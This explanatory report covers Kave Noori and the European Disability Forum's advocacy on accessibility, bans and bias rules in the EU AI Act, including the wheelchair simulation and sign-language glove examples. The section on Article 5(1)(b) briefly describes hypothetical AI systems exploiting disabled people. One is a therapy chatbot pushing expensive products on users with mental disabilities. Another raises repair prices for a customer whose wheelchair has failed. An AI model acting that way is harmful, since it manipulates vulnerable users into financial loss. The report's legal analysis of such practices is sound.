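# Kave Noori and the European Disability Forum on disability rights in the EU AI Act

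## Who is Kave Noori, and why does he say AI rules must deal with disability?

Kave Noori is the artificial intelligence policy officer of the European Disability Forum (EDF), the umbrella body of Europe's disability organisations. He has held the post since January 2023. He works mostly on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets rules for AI systems in the European Union according to the risk they pose. The EU institutions were still negotiating its wording when he joined.

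Persons with disabilities and their families run the European Disability Forum (EDF), which says it represents the interests of more than 100 million Europeans (*EDF disability priorities for the Hungarian Presidency 2024*, 2024). Noori came to EDF from disability rights advocacy, privacy law and IT support, and has a background in Swedish administrative law, according to EDF's *Kave Noori's Biography*. He sits on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the European Commission on applying the law. He also writes for the Swedish Data Protection Forum (weekly, according to *Kave Noori*, his speaker page for the privacy conference CPDP).

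Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal standards body, also put Noori on its 17-member technical committee on AI, which produced a voluntary national standard, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). The committee's chair was Jutta Treviranus, a professor of inclusive design at OCAD University in Toronto. Noori builds much of his argument on a driving story that comes from her.

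At EDF he works on the "Inclusive AI" project, which runs from the start of 2023 to the end of 2027. The European AI & Society Fund pays for it. The European Disability Forum's *Disability Inclusive Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the project's three strands: lobbying EU policymakers on the Act and its accompanying technical standards, teaching EDF's member organisations about AI, and explaining disability to inventors, scientists and policymakers. The teaching included a series of plain-language articles in 2023. Noori signed the August article, on how chatbots work, and an October one on how developers train AI. He has since written a guide to the finished law, *A disability-inclusive Artificial Intelligence Act* (Noori, 2024).

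### How the EU made the Act, and how the Act sorts AI

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the national governments, each decide on amendments. Both must then accept the same text, which they usually reach in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive would have left each country to write its own version.

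The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, and the Council fixed its position in December 2022, a month before Noori started. Parliament did not vote until June 2023, so a newcomer could still get wording into the text there. He could build on earlier EDF work. In November 2021, Mher Hakobyan, then EDF's accessibility officer, had complained in a submission to the UN (European Disability Forum, 2021) that the proposal mentioned neither the UN disability convention nor the EU's accessibility legislation.

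The Act sorts AI mostly by what people use it for. Article 5 bans some practices outright. The next tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell if they meet strict duties. These systems are either part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring or deciding on benefits. Some other systems carry only transparency duties, such as telling a chatbot's users that they are talking to a machine. The Act places almost no specific duties on most other AI.

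Disability organisations' summaries often add a middle tier for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks). The European Disability Forum's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* does this, as does *Ethical Use of AI in Services for People with Disabilities* (2024), a briefing from EPR, a network of disability service providers. This is an understandable mistake. The Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and when a company builds such a model into a high-risk system, both sets of rules matter.

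Noori calls the Act a product safety law rather than a human rights law in his May 2025 slides, *AI from the perspective of people with disabilities* (Noori). He argues that its tiers suit the majority and leave disabled people underprotected. Sorting systems by use does have this weakness, because an app that is a convenience for most customers may be the only way one customer can communicate, and its tier is the same for all of them.

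### What the disability convention requires

Noori wants the Act to be based on a human rights treaty, the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD), which binds the EU and all its member states. Gerard Quinn, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, explained what the CRPD means for AI in *Rights of persons with disabilities* (Quinn, 2021). He drew on 35 submissions from governments, institutions and civil society.

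Article 5, on equality, requires states to prohibit discrimination on the basis of disability and to ensure reasonable accommodation, an adjustment that lets a particular person exercise a right on an equal basis with others. Hiring software shows how AI can conflict with these duties. A developer trains the system on employees the firm considered successful, and the system builds a profile from them and looks for applicants who match. If the firm rarely hired disabled people, the profile will not resemble them. Quinn adds that almost nobody running such a tool considers whether an accommodation would have let the rejected applicant do the job. In his view, the duty to accommodate can also apply in advance. An employer that buys an AI interview tool can foresee that it will misread some candidates, and should act before one of them applies.

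Article 9, on accessibility, requires states to take measures so that disabled people can use information and communication technology, and to promote accessible design "at an early stage". Quinn deliberately puts accessibility behind equal treatment, though it is what most people think of when they hear "disability" and "technology" together. The order matters because accessibility doesn't prevent unfair scoring. A blind applicant may be able to use a hiring chatbot with a screen reader and still get a low score because of her disability. If the developer keeps the chatbot's workings secret, she may never learn what happened.

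Article 4(3) of the CRPD requires states to closely consult disabled people and actively involve them, through their representative organisations, when making laws and policies that concern them. Quinn goes further, writing that it requires such engagement in the development, procurement and deployment of AI systems.

That is a generous reading, because the CRPD binds states, not private developers. Article 4(1)(e) is a better legal basis, since it obliges states to eliminate discrimination by private enterprises as well as by public bodies. A government can act on that by requiring companies to consult disability organisations. So the people who drafted the AI Act had a clear duty to hear these organisations, but developers would have the same duty only if another law created it. Quinn's own advice to businesses consists of recommendations.

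### Benefits and harms

Noori's best-known statement of his case, in the European AI & Society Fund's 2023 *Interview with Kave Noori and Marine Uldry from the European Disability Forum*, is less legal. Uldry was EDF's human rights policy coordinator. The published text does not show which of them gave which answer, so its views should be attributed to both. The interviewer was also their funder, which may explain the lack of hard questions.

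They begin with the benefits of AI. A voice-controlled assistant lets someone work the lights, the television or the washing machine. A journalist with limited mobility can dictate articles, and in this case they call AI a "superpower" because it lets the person do something otherwise impossible. These benefits depend on developers having considered accessibility, usability and price. Noori's later slides add textbooks that adapt to how a child learns, an app that describes surroundings to people with low vision, and planning aids for people with Alzheimer's, autism or ADHD.

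In those slides, he lists speech-to-text as both an opportunity and a risk. It can help a hard-of-hearing person when no interpreter is available, but it fails to recognise the way some hard-of-hearing people speak. Other risks he lists are exam software that flags behaviour common among disabled students as cheating, and emotion recognition that mistakes the grammar of sign language for aggression.

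In the European Disability Forum's *Training an Artificial Intelligence*, Noori writes that when people use AI unsafely, humans are most likely at fault, not the machines, because humans choose the data, decide how much to test and judge when a product is ready. If he is right, rules can help, since they can govern each of those decisions.

### The wheelchair in the simulation

Treviranus once took part in an experiment with machine-learning models for self-driving cars. The simulation included a friend of hers who uses a wheelchair and tends to cross intersections by pulling it backwards. The model failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the simulated car ran her over. More data is the usual remedy for an inaccurate model, so the model was trained on more traffic situations. According to the interview, the car then ran her over with even greater certainty.

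This anecdote dates back to at least 2019, when it opened *AI som inte diskriminerar*, a notice from the Swedish disability federation Funktionsrätt Sverige for an event with Treviranus. The American advocacy group DREDF retells what appears to be the same test in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, without naming the researcher. It adds that the friend propels herself with her feet and legs, and it calls such evidence anecdotal. None of these accounts identifies the model or gives a confidence figure. The story cannot show how often driving systems miss wheelchair users, especially the systems on the road now.

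There is still a plausible mechanism for the second half of the story. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one crossing in 10,000 shows a person travelling backwards. A training set of 100,000 crossings then contains about ten such cases, and a set of a million contains about a hundred. In both sets, a model that gets only these cases wrong is right 99.99% of the time, so training that rewards average accuracy does little to correct it. The larger set also adds 900,000 crossings, nearly all of which fit the rule that people move in the direction they face. The model therefore applies that rule with more confidence, even to the woman it does not fit.

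The Canadian standard calls this "statistical discrimination", meaning the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average. By its definition, the problem is separate from ordinary bias in data and "cannot be addressed by ensuring proportional representation in data". Even if disabled people make up a fifth of both the population and the data, each particular way of being disabled may still be very rare.

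Quinn is more hopeful. He accepts that disability is too fluid and varied to record in a data set the way one records age, but he thinks a fully representative set is "challenging, but not impossible". The two positions are closer than they look, because engineers can only correct for the gaps they know about. An engineer who knew that some wheelchair users move backwards could collect thousands of examples, far beyond their real share, and might well fix that error. But there would always be other people she had missed, since even people with the "same" disability live very different lives, as the AI Now Institute (2019) pointed out. Collecting more detail also creates a privacy risk. A few linked characteristics can be enough to identify a person in a supposedly anonymous data set, according to an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2026).

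Noori partly holds both views. In his October 2023 article, he asks developers to select data that reflect human diversity, but he also writes that people are sometimes too complex and different for an equation to represent them properly. If the second claim is true, better data cannot fully solve the problem. The Canadian standard reflects that conclusion and calls for a right to choose an equitable alternative to the AI system.

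### The sign-language glove

The other example in the interview is about well-meaning inventors. Several have independently won innovation prizes for a glove that turns sign language into text or speech. Two University of Washington undergraduates, for example, won a Lemelson-MIT Student Prize for their SignAloud gloves. Sensors in the gloves measure hand position and movement, according to KQED's *Invention Translates Sign Language Into Speech; Some in Deaf Community Unimpressed*.

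Sign languages use more than the hands. The interviewees estimate that facial expression and the tilt of the neck and upper body carry about 70% of a message. They cite no study for this figure, and it is not obvious how anyone would measure it, but their argument doesn't depend on it. They explain that "Are you hungry?" and "You are hungry" differ only in things like lowered eyebrows, a tilted head and a body that leans forward, and a glove registers none of these. The neuroscience blog Donders Wonders supports the general point: facial expressions can have grammatical functions, and signers combine many elements at once rather than just stringing signs together.

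The interviewees worry that a prize for a useless glove may lead politicians to conclude that a machine can now replace sign-language interpreters. EDF was more relaxed about this before Noori's time. Its 2021 submission to the UN listed AI that translates sign language into written text among the opportunities.

They conclude from the glove that developers must consult people with experience of different disabilities as soon as they have an idea. An inventor who tries to imagine what disabled people need will get it wrong, because people are more complex than the inventor can imagine. Treviranus goes further in *The Human Starburst*, a podcast from This is HCD, where she argues that disabled people should help frame the problem. By that standard, consulting deaf people as soon as someone thinks of the glove is still too late, because someone has already decided that they need a device.

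The glove supports the demand for consultation better than the driving simulation does. Almost any signer could have told the inventors what was wrong in the first five minutes, but it is much less clear that a meeting with a disability organisation would have brought up one woman's habit at intersections. For her case, a more promising idea comes from Treviranus's talk *We Count*, which described disabled people as the "stress testers" of our systems. The simulation was a stress test of this kind, because someone who knew an unusual pedestrian tested the model on her behaviour before there was a real car.

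The interviewees say that few people can do this work. Getting AI onto the disability movement's agenda has been "an uphill battle". In many countries, members of the European Disability Forum (EDF) have little money and are busy making sure that people have shelter and social support. Others stay silent because they feel they would need a computer science degree to speak about AI. Noori addresses this fear in EDF's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, where he argues that AI is not magic and that disabled people can raise their concerns without being experts in it.

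## How did accessibility become a duty in the AI Act, and which systems does it leave out?

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not require anyone to make an AI system accessible. It only suggested that providers of non-high-risk AI could promise to do so in a voluntary code of conduct. The final Act requires accessibility, but only for high-risk systems. EDF had asked for a requirement that covered all AI.

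### What EDF asked for before Noori arrived

The European Disability Forum (EDF) called the voluntary approach paternalistic in its *Position Paper on the European Commission Proposal for Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021). It wanted accessibility to be mandatory for AI systems "irrespective of level of risk" and for their instruction manuals. This was partly for safety, since a disabled passenger who cannot operate the controls of a self-driving car is in danger, and so is someone who has no accessible instructions for stopping a malfunctioning appliance. EDF also pointed out that disabled people work in AI, or would if they could use the tools.

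The contact for the campaign was Mher Hakobyan, the accessibility officer. Noori had no part in it. The European Disability Forum's *EU law must ensure trustworthy and accessible Artificial Intelligence* summarises the demands and adds that accessibility checks should be part of the conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows, before selling a high-risk system, that it meets the Act's technical requirements.

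A duty to be "accessible" is of little use without a definition of the word. The European Disability Forum's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a short paper from April 2022, takes its definition from Annex I of the European Accessibility Act, which describes what makes a product or service accessible. Article 2 of that directive lists the products and services it covers. EDF admitted that the list was limited and did not address AI directly, but it argued that the description in Annex I "can be easily applied to AI systems". Lawmakers could therefore use the description without the list. Article 24 already allows for this, since a product that meets Annex I counts as meeting accessibility obligations in other EU laws, unless those laws provide otherwise. EDF gave several examples of laws that refer to the directive, including the EU's regulation on rail passengers' rights.

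The proposal was clever because it reused rules that lawmakers had already passed. It also shaped the sentence that ended up in the Act and the current disagreement over its meaning.

### The amendment of May 2023

On 1 April 2023, three months after Noori started, the board of the European Disability Forum (EDF) adopted its *Resolution on the EU Artificial intelligence Act* (2023), which repeated the demand for mandatory accessibility regardless of risk. On 8 May, EDF asked the two parliamentary committees in charge of the Act, Internal Market and Civil Liberties, to mandate accessibility and to make the Act refer to the European Accessibility Act. The 8 May date comes from Agence Europe's *European Disability Forum calls on MEPs to ensure accessibility of artificial intelligence* (2023).

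Noori and his colleague Marine Uldry said in a 2023 interview with the European AI & Society Fund that "through hard work and some miracles" EDF persuaded the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs to add mandatory accessibility for high-risk AI "about 3 days before the vote". The rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, were the members who steered the law through Parliament, and the shadow rapporteurs followed it for the other political groups.

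They did not say which of two votes they meant. The committees adopted their text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The vote was almost certainly the one in committee, because EDF was still asking for the provision on 8 May, exactly three days earlier. A late addition would also have been harder in June, because the political groups had made a deal in the spring. One member said it bound them to support the compromise "without the possibility of tabling alternative amendments", according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament moves closer to adoption of AI Act* (2023). If the three days are right, the public appeal probably came at the end of the lobbying, since the interviewees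 themselves mention many earlier meetings.

EDF is the only source for the timing. Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* confirms that negotiators changed the text shortly before the committee vote, but the changes it lists are on matters such as foundation models and fines, not accessibility. Accessibility is also missing from the summary of the committees' report in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

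There is better evidence that EDF influenced the wording. The position that the European Parliament adopted in June adds a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The recital begins with the duties of the Union and its member states as signatories to the CRPD: to protect disabled people from discrimination and promote their equality, to give them equal access to information technology, and to respect their privacy. EDF's 2021 position paper opens its argument with the same duties in the same order, and both texts contain the words "legally obliged to protect persons with disabilities from discrimination". Some of the shared language comes from the CRPD, but the convention covers dozens of subjects and does not single out these three. Someone in Parliament very probably worked from EDF's paper or from a text that drew on it. EDF published the paper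 more than a year before Noori joined, so the credit for the recital belongs largely to Hakobyan's period.

### What the coalition contributed

EDF lobbied as part of a coalition of human rights organisations. In the interview, Noori and Uldry name European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty Tech, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch as close partners in it. They say the members advised each other and supported each other's positions, which let EDF fight for things that matter to the whole disability movement.

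The division of labour went back to 2021, when EDF explained in a footnote to its position paper that it would propose its own amendments on subjects that particularly mattered to disabled people, such as accessibility and privacy, and support its partners on wider ones, such as governance. Eight digital rights and civil liberties groups, including EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, then helped draft the April 2022 paper on accessibility, so members of Parliament who received it could see that the request came from more than one interest group.

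The interviewees acknowledge that the arrangement had a drawback. Some issues matter greatly to particular EDF members, who would have benefited from lobbying on their own as well, but most lacked the resources. A joint position tends to favour concerns that all disabled people share, so accessibility suits it much better than, say, one group's concerns about one kind of software.

### From disappointment to a "partial win"

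On the day of the plenary vote, the European Disability Forum regretted in *Artificial Intelligence Act* that Parliament's position covered accessibility only in high-risk systems and that no political group had tabled amendments to extend it to all AI. The spring deal largely explains why none did, but the groups had made an exception for biometric identification, on which they planned a separate vote. They could presumably have made one for accessibility too if any of them had cared enough.

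The amendment then went to the trilogue, which Noori and Uldry had named as the next challenge because the member states could still reject it. The member states accepted it with a change. Parliament's article had required only that a high-risk system "complies with accessibility requirements", with the accessibility directives named in the recital, but the final article names both directives itself. The negotiators also shortened "full, equal, and unrestricted access" in the recital to "full and equal access".

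The European Disability Forum (EDF) called the agreement between the EU institutions a "partial win on accessibility" in the title of its statement, *AI Act agreement*. EDF welcomed the accessibility duty for high-risk systems, and its president, Yannis Vardakastanis, called on the EU to close the remaining gap in human rights protection with future initiatives. The statement lists Noori only as a contact. The coalition took the same view of accessibility in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), and Noori used nearly the same words in his October 2024 guide.

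"Partial win" is a fair description, because for everything below the high-risk tier the Act ended roughly where the Commission had started. Article 95 of the final text lists accessibility for disabled people as a subject for voluntary codes. Member states only have to facilitate these codes, and companies are free to ignore them. The European Union of the Deaf (EUD), in *Historic moment as the EU Parliament adopts...*, its statement on the vote for the Act, is too generous when it counts as a positive that member states must draw up the codes.

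EDF also gained a change to the rules on chatbots and deepfakes. In 2021, it had noticed that the proposal mentioned accessible information about them in a recital but not in the article itself. Article 50(5) of the final Act requires these notices to conform to "the applicable accessibility requirements". The notice that a chatbot is a machine must therefore be accessible to blind users even if the chatbot is outside the high-risk tier and they cannot use the rest of the conversation.

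### How Article 16(l) works

Article 16 lists the duties of providers of high-risk systems. Article 16(l) requires them to ensure that their systems meet accessibility requirements "in accordance with" two directives, the Web Accessibility Directive (2016/2102) and the European Accessibility Act (2019/882).

The duty therefore falls on the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. An employer that only buys a hiring tool is a deployer, so Article 16(l) does not apply to it. EDF objected in 2022 that the proposal placed no accessibility requirements on those who use AI, and this part of its objection still applies.

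The AI Act does not describe accessibility in technical terms, so providers have to look for the details in two directives. The Web Accessibility Directive covers the websites and mobile apps of public bodies. The European Accessibility Act covers a list of consumer products and services, such as smartphones, ticket machines, consumer banking and online shopping.

Recital 80 explains the purpose of the accessibility duty by invoking universal design, the idea that a product should work for as many people as possible without special adaptation. It calls on providers to comply "by design". For example, a provider should consider screen readers when first drafting a form, rather than after a complaint. The recital also refers to everyone "potentially affected by or using" AI, which would include a blind recruiter as well as a blind applicant. A recital can help a court interpret an article,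 but it cannot create a duty that the article lacks.

The directives describe accessibility in fairly general terms, but engineers need specific requirements to test against. Noori points providers to EN 301 549, the European standard on accessibility for information technology. It turns the directives' aims into checks, such as whether a person can complete a form using only a keyboard, whether a screen reader can identify each button and whether a video has captions. He also mentions EN 17161, which covers how an organisation manages design for a wide range of users.

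EN 301 549 is a harmonised standard under the Web Accessibility Directive. A public body that follows it is presumed to have a compliant website, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. Noori expects providers of high-risk AI to be able to demonstrate compliance in the same way. This is sensible advice, but the legal position is a little weaker than it sounds, because the AI Act's own presumption for following harmonised standards applies to the technical requirements in Section 2 of its high-risk chapter. The accessibility duty in Article 16(l) is in Section 3, so a provider must rely on the presumptions in the directives.

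The same placement explains why EDF did not get the accessibility checks it wanted. The conformity assessment tests a system only against Section 2, so a provider can complete it properly and still breach Article 16(l). The Act allows fines for that breach, but it doesn't require anyone to check accessibility before the system goes on sale.

Nor does EN 301 549 test whether a system judges people fairly, which is the problem Quinn put ahead of accessibility.

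### A hiring tool and an app that describes images

A tool that interviews and ranks applicants for a private company is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment, so its provider has to comply with the accessibility duty in Article 16(l). The European Disability Forum tells its members that no high-risk system can be put into use in the EU unless it meets the accessibility standards.

The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *EU AI Act*, reads the article more narrowly. It advises companies that the requirements apply where a high-risk system is already "within the scope of EU accessibility legislation". The European Accessibility Act does not list recruitment software for private employers, and a private company's job portal is not a public-sector website. On this reading, the provider of the hiring tool may have no duty under Article 16(l) to make it accessible to applicants, while a city council's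 job portal would have to be accessible, as existing law already required.

The words "in accordance with" allow either reading. Hogan Lovells can argue that a reference to a directive includes that directive's limits. Article 16(l) would still serve a purpose under this reading, because the Web Accessibility Directive binds public bodies but not their software suppliers, and the AI Act adds its own fines.

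EDF still has the better argument. The subject of the sentence is "the high-risk AI system", with no "where applicable" to narrow it. Few of the uses in Annex III resemble online shopping or ticket machines, so the narrow reading would exempt most of the private sector from a duty that recital 80 presents as a consequence of the CRPD. EDF's 2022 paper also shows that borrowing the directives' requirements without their list of products and services was a known technique, though it is evidence of what EDF wanted, not of what the member states agreed to. Adding a phrase such as "whether or not those directives apply to the system" would have prevented the dispute. No court has had to resolve it, because the AI Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026 (on EUR-Lex), postponed the high-risk duties.

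Noori's guide gives the example of Be My AI, an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model that describes images to blind people, who might use it to read a letter or find the right tin in the cupboard. Annex III does not list describing images as a use, so Article 16(l) does not apply on any reading. Such an app has to be accessible only if one of the directives covers it independently of the AI Act. The Web Accessibility Directive probably does if a public library offers it as its own app, and the European Accessibility Act probably does if a manufacturer builds the function into a smartphone's operating system. A free app from a private developer may well fall under neither.

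Noori finds this "particularly unfortunate" because many of the tools disabled people use are general-purpose or low-risk AI. He is right about the gap, though this app is not the best example of it. A developer who builds for blind users already has a strong reason to support screen readers, because nobody would use the product otherwise. The gap matters more for products made for the general public, such as a voice assistant that can't recognize a disabled user's speech, because their developers could lose every disabled customer and barely notice.

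### Can a low-risk system be high-risk for disabled people?

EDF argues for a wider duty on the grounds that a system that poses little risk to most people can pose a high risk to disabled people. The factual claim is plainly true. When a thermostat's voice control fails, most people can walk over and set it by hand, but someone who can't may spend the night in a cold room.

The self-driving car, which EDF used in both 2021 and 2022, is a weaker example. Article 16(l) does not cover it because the Act leaves motor vehicles to separate EU legislation on vehicle approval, not because anyone considers such a car low-risk. When the Commission adds rules under that legislation, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements in Section 2, but not the accessibility duty, which falls outside that section. Extending Article 16(l) to low-risk AI would therefore not have helped EDF's passenger,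 who needs a change in vehicle law.

One objection to EDF's position is that duties should be proportionate. Parliament wanted even the requirements for high-risk systems to avoid "undue regulatory burdens", and most AI poses far less risk. Noori's examples of low-risk AI include spam filters and video games. But an accessibility rule would add little cost for a spam filter, which has almost no interface. The European Accessibility Act also shows how to limit the burden. It exempts very small companies that provide services, and it excuses others where compliance would be disproportionate. Lawmakers could have copied those exceptions along with the requirements. The cost would then have fallen mainly on larger companies whose products people use directly, and these seem like the right companies to pay it.

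Another reply is that existing law already covers much of this gap. The technology writer Yonah Welker, in *Can the EU AI Act embrace people's needs while redefining algorithms?*, notes that the Act does not cover every case but may complement accessibility, equality and social protection laws. Welker was not answering EDF, but the point weakens its case. Phones, banking apps and online shops have to be accessible whether or not they contain AI. EDF itself observed in 2021 that procurement law requires accessibility when public bodies buy AI systems. The systems still not covered include many home appliances, much of the software people use at work and some standalone apps. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) calls the Act's treatment of accessibility "niche and apparently non-mandatory", which is accurate for these systems but not for high-risk ones.

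Meeting the demand to include general-purpose AI would do little for a screen-reader user if the duty fell only on the model's developer. A model such as GPT-4 has no buttons or text size, so there is little to test against EN 301 549. The chatbot or app that a company builds on the model, which Noori's glossary distinguishes from the model itself, does have an interface, so a duty on its provider would help the user directly.

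An accessibility duty would not address every risk in EDF's argument, either. If the image app reads "take one tablet" as "take four", the user is in danger even if the interface is fully accessible. Accuracy is a separate requirement, which the Act imposes only on high-risk systems.

EDF's 2021 position relied on Article 9 of the CRPD, which covers barriers whether or not they are dangerous, so it did not really depend on risk. A person who cannot use the software at her new job has a good complaint even if she is in no danger. Article 9 is a better foundation than the claim about hidden high risk, because critics can answer that claim by saying that lawmakers should just move the few dangerous systems into Annex III.

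## Which uses of AI did EDF want banned, and what does the Act do about them?

In 2021, the European Disability Forum asked lawmakers to move most of the uses in Annex III from the high-risk tier to the bans in Article 5. Under this proposal, AI would have had no part in deciding who gets a university place, a job, a loan or a disability benefit, and very little in policing and border control. Lawmakers left nearly all of these uses on the high-risk list, but added several new bans that cover part of what EDF wanted.

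EDF wanted these bans mainly because disabled people already face discrimination in all these areas and AI could amplify it. It also doubted that equality law could deal with the problem, since job candidates often don't know that an algorithm has assessed them. It feared border software that judges whether an asylum seeker is a "health risk".

The European Disability Forum's board repeated the demands in its April 2023 resolution. Noori had joined the Forum by then, but only after it drew up the list.

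| Use of AI | What EDF wanted | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition | A ban in public spaces and online, for public and private bodies | Bans live use by police in public spaces, with three exceptions; treats other uses as high-risk |
| Biometric categorisation | A ban | Bans inferring race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation; treats inferring other protected traits as high-risk |
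| Emotion recognition | A ban, except for research and assistive technology with safeguards | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; treats it as high-risk elsewhere |
| Access to education and jobs | A ban | Treats it as high-risk |
| Access to essential services and benefits | A ban, except for prioritising emergency calls | Bans social scoring; treats decisions on public benefits, credit, life and health insurance and emergency calls as high-risk |
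| Policing | A ban, except for detecting deepfakes and assessing evidence | Bans predicting crime solely from someone's profile or personality; treats many other uses as high-risk |
| Migration, asylum and border control | A ban, except for checking travel documents and helping officials examine applications | Treats most listed uses, such as lie detectors and risk assessments, as high-risk |

EDF's exceptions are hard to reconcile with the rest of its list. It would have banned software that sorts job applications but allowed software that helps officials examine asylum claims, where a mistake can lead to someone's death.

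EDF's warning about face recognition has held up better. In 2021, it objected that police could film a public square and identify people from the footage later, and the final Act still allows this. In the second version of his guide for EDF's members, Noori (2025) points to Hungary, where the government criminalised taking part in the 2025 Pride parade and threatened to identify participants by face recognition.

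### Exploiting a disability

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out four conditions, all required: someone must sell or use the system, the system must exploit the vulnerability, this must materially distort a person's behaviour (whether or not anyone intended it to), and the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

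One of the Commission's examples is a therapy chatbot that takes advantage of its users' mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. The users lose money on things they would otherwise have refused to buy. If the loss is significant, the company has broken the law even if it never meant the chatbot to do this.

The Commission says an inaccessible interface does not count as exploitation, because it does not target anyone's vulnerability. Noori reports this to EDF's members without objecting, and it seems the right reading. A banking app that a blind customer can't use doesn't take advantage of her blindness to make her do anything, so her complaint belongs under the accessibility rules.

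The condition about behaviour excludes far more. A hiring tool that rejects a deaf applicant influences the employer but does not change what the applicant does. EUD fairly counts the ban among the Act's positive points, but the ban is about manipulation, so most disability discrimination by AI falls outside it, however harmful.

Noori thinks Article 5(1)(a), the general ban on harmful manipulation, will often protect disabled people more than Article 5(1)(b). His example is a wheelchair user, who is not necessarily easier to deceive than anyone else. That is true, but Article 5(1)(b) does not require deception, and the Commission says it covers physical vulnerabilities. If an AI system raises the price of an urgent repair because it detects that a customer's only wheelchair has broken down, it might well exploit her disability without misleading her.

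### When does a benefits assessment become social scoring?

Article 5(1)(c) bans some AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the resulting score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. It covers companies as well as public bodies.

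Noori illustrates the difference between lawful and banned uses with an application for disability benefits. An authority may use AI to assess the applicant's needs from her medical history and, where appropriate, records of past help. This is high-risk but lawful. If the authority also checks whether she used to drink heavily and lowers her support because she did, he believes the ban applies. Her past drinking has no bearing on how much help she needs in the shower, though it would be relevant if she had asked for help with alcohol dependency.

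The European Commission gives a similar example, in which a public labour agency scores unemployed people to decide who gets support. Age and education are relevant, but the scoring becomes prohibited when the agency adds marital status, chronic illness and addiction.

So relevance matters more than where the data came from. The authority may use medical records, which also come from another setting, because they bear on the decision. Noori simplifies a little when he writes that the ban applies if authorities use too much data or irrelevant data. The ban also requires scoring "over a certain period of time", which a single check may not amount to, and the AI's score must play a sufficiently important role in the outcome.

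The ban is weakest where national law allows the scoring. The Commission accepts scoring for a specific, legitimate purpose under national laws that define the relevant data and keep the treatment proportionate. A government whose benefit rules listed drinking history as relevant data would have a better defence, but those rules would still have to comply with EU law.

A dispute in Denmark shows how hard it is to decide what counts as social scoring. In November 2024, Amnesty International reported that the welfare agency Udbetaling Danmark used up to 60 algorithmic models to flag people for fraud investigations. Amnesty warned of discrimination against disabled people, migrants, people on low incomes and others, and argued that the system could count as social scoring. The Danish authorities disagreed, according to Noori's summary.

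Under the Commission's guidelines, which came out three months later, singling people out for inspection is already unfavourable treatment, so Amnesty would not need to show that anyone lost a benefit. But an agency may look for fraud using relevant data that it collected lawfully. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on what data each model uses, and Amnesty had only partial access to four of the models. A regulator would be in a better position, because the Commission expects the agency to prove that its scoring is justified.

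A ban on the models would not have stopped one of the worst practices in Amnesty's report, because a person carried it out. A woman in a focus group described the humiliation of having a social worker in her home, even while she showered, to measure how much help she needed.

A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026).

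### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in educational institutions. The European Commission reads this as also protecting job applicants and prospective students. But it limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, posture or typing rhythm.

Two similar video interviews can therefore fall under different rules. An employer may not use software that infers from an autistic applicant's face that she lacks enthusiasm, but it may use software that transcribes her answers and scores the words, which the Act classifies as high-risk. The ban also doesn't cover exam software that tracks a student's eyes to detect cheating, as long as the software doesn't infer emotions. So the ban does little about the false accusations of cheating that Noori warns of.

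EDF wanted to keep emotion recognition as an assistive technology. The Commission agrees that the exception for medical reasons covers tools that help autistic people or improve accessibility for blind or deaf people, but it limits "therapeutic uses" to certified medical devices. An ordinary phone app that alerts a blind employee when a colleague looks annoyed could be very useful to her, but it probably has no such certificate, so it is unclear whether she may use it at work.

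Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, so police and border officials may still use it if another law allows it. The ban does not cover a border camera that mistakes a deaf asylum seeker's signing for aggression. Recital 44 expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, and it justifies the ban by the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students. That reasoning applies even more strongly at a border, where the official has more power than any employer. EDF was right that limiting the ban to work and education makes little sense.

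### Checking the data for bias

Article 10 is the main safeguard against discrimination for the uses that remain legal but high-risk. It requires providers to train, validate and test their systems on relevant and sufficiently representative data. They must also look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take measures to prevent and reduce them.

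EUD complains that nothing in Article 10 ensures that the data reflect the diversity of disability. The article never mentions disability. It refers to EU discrimination law, but that law protects disabled people only in employment, as EDF pointed out in 2021. For an exam system or a benefits system, the duty therefore depends mainly on the article's wider reference to fundamental rights.

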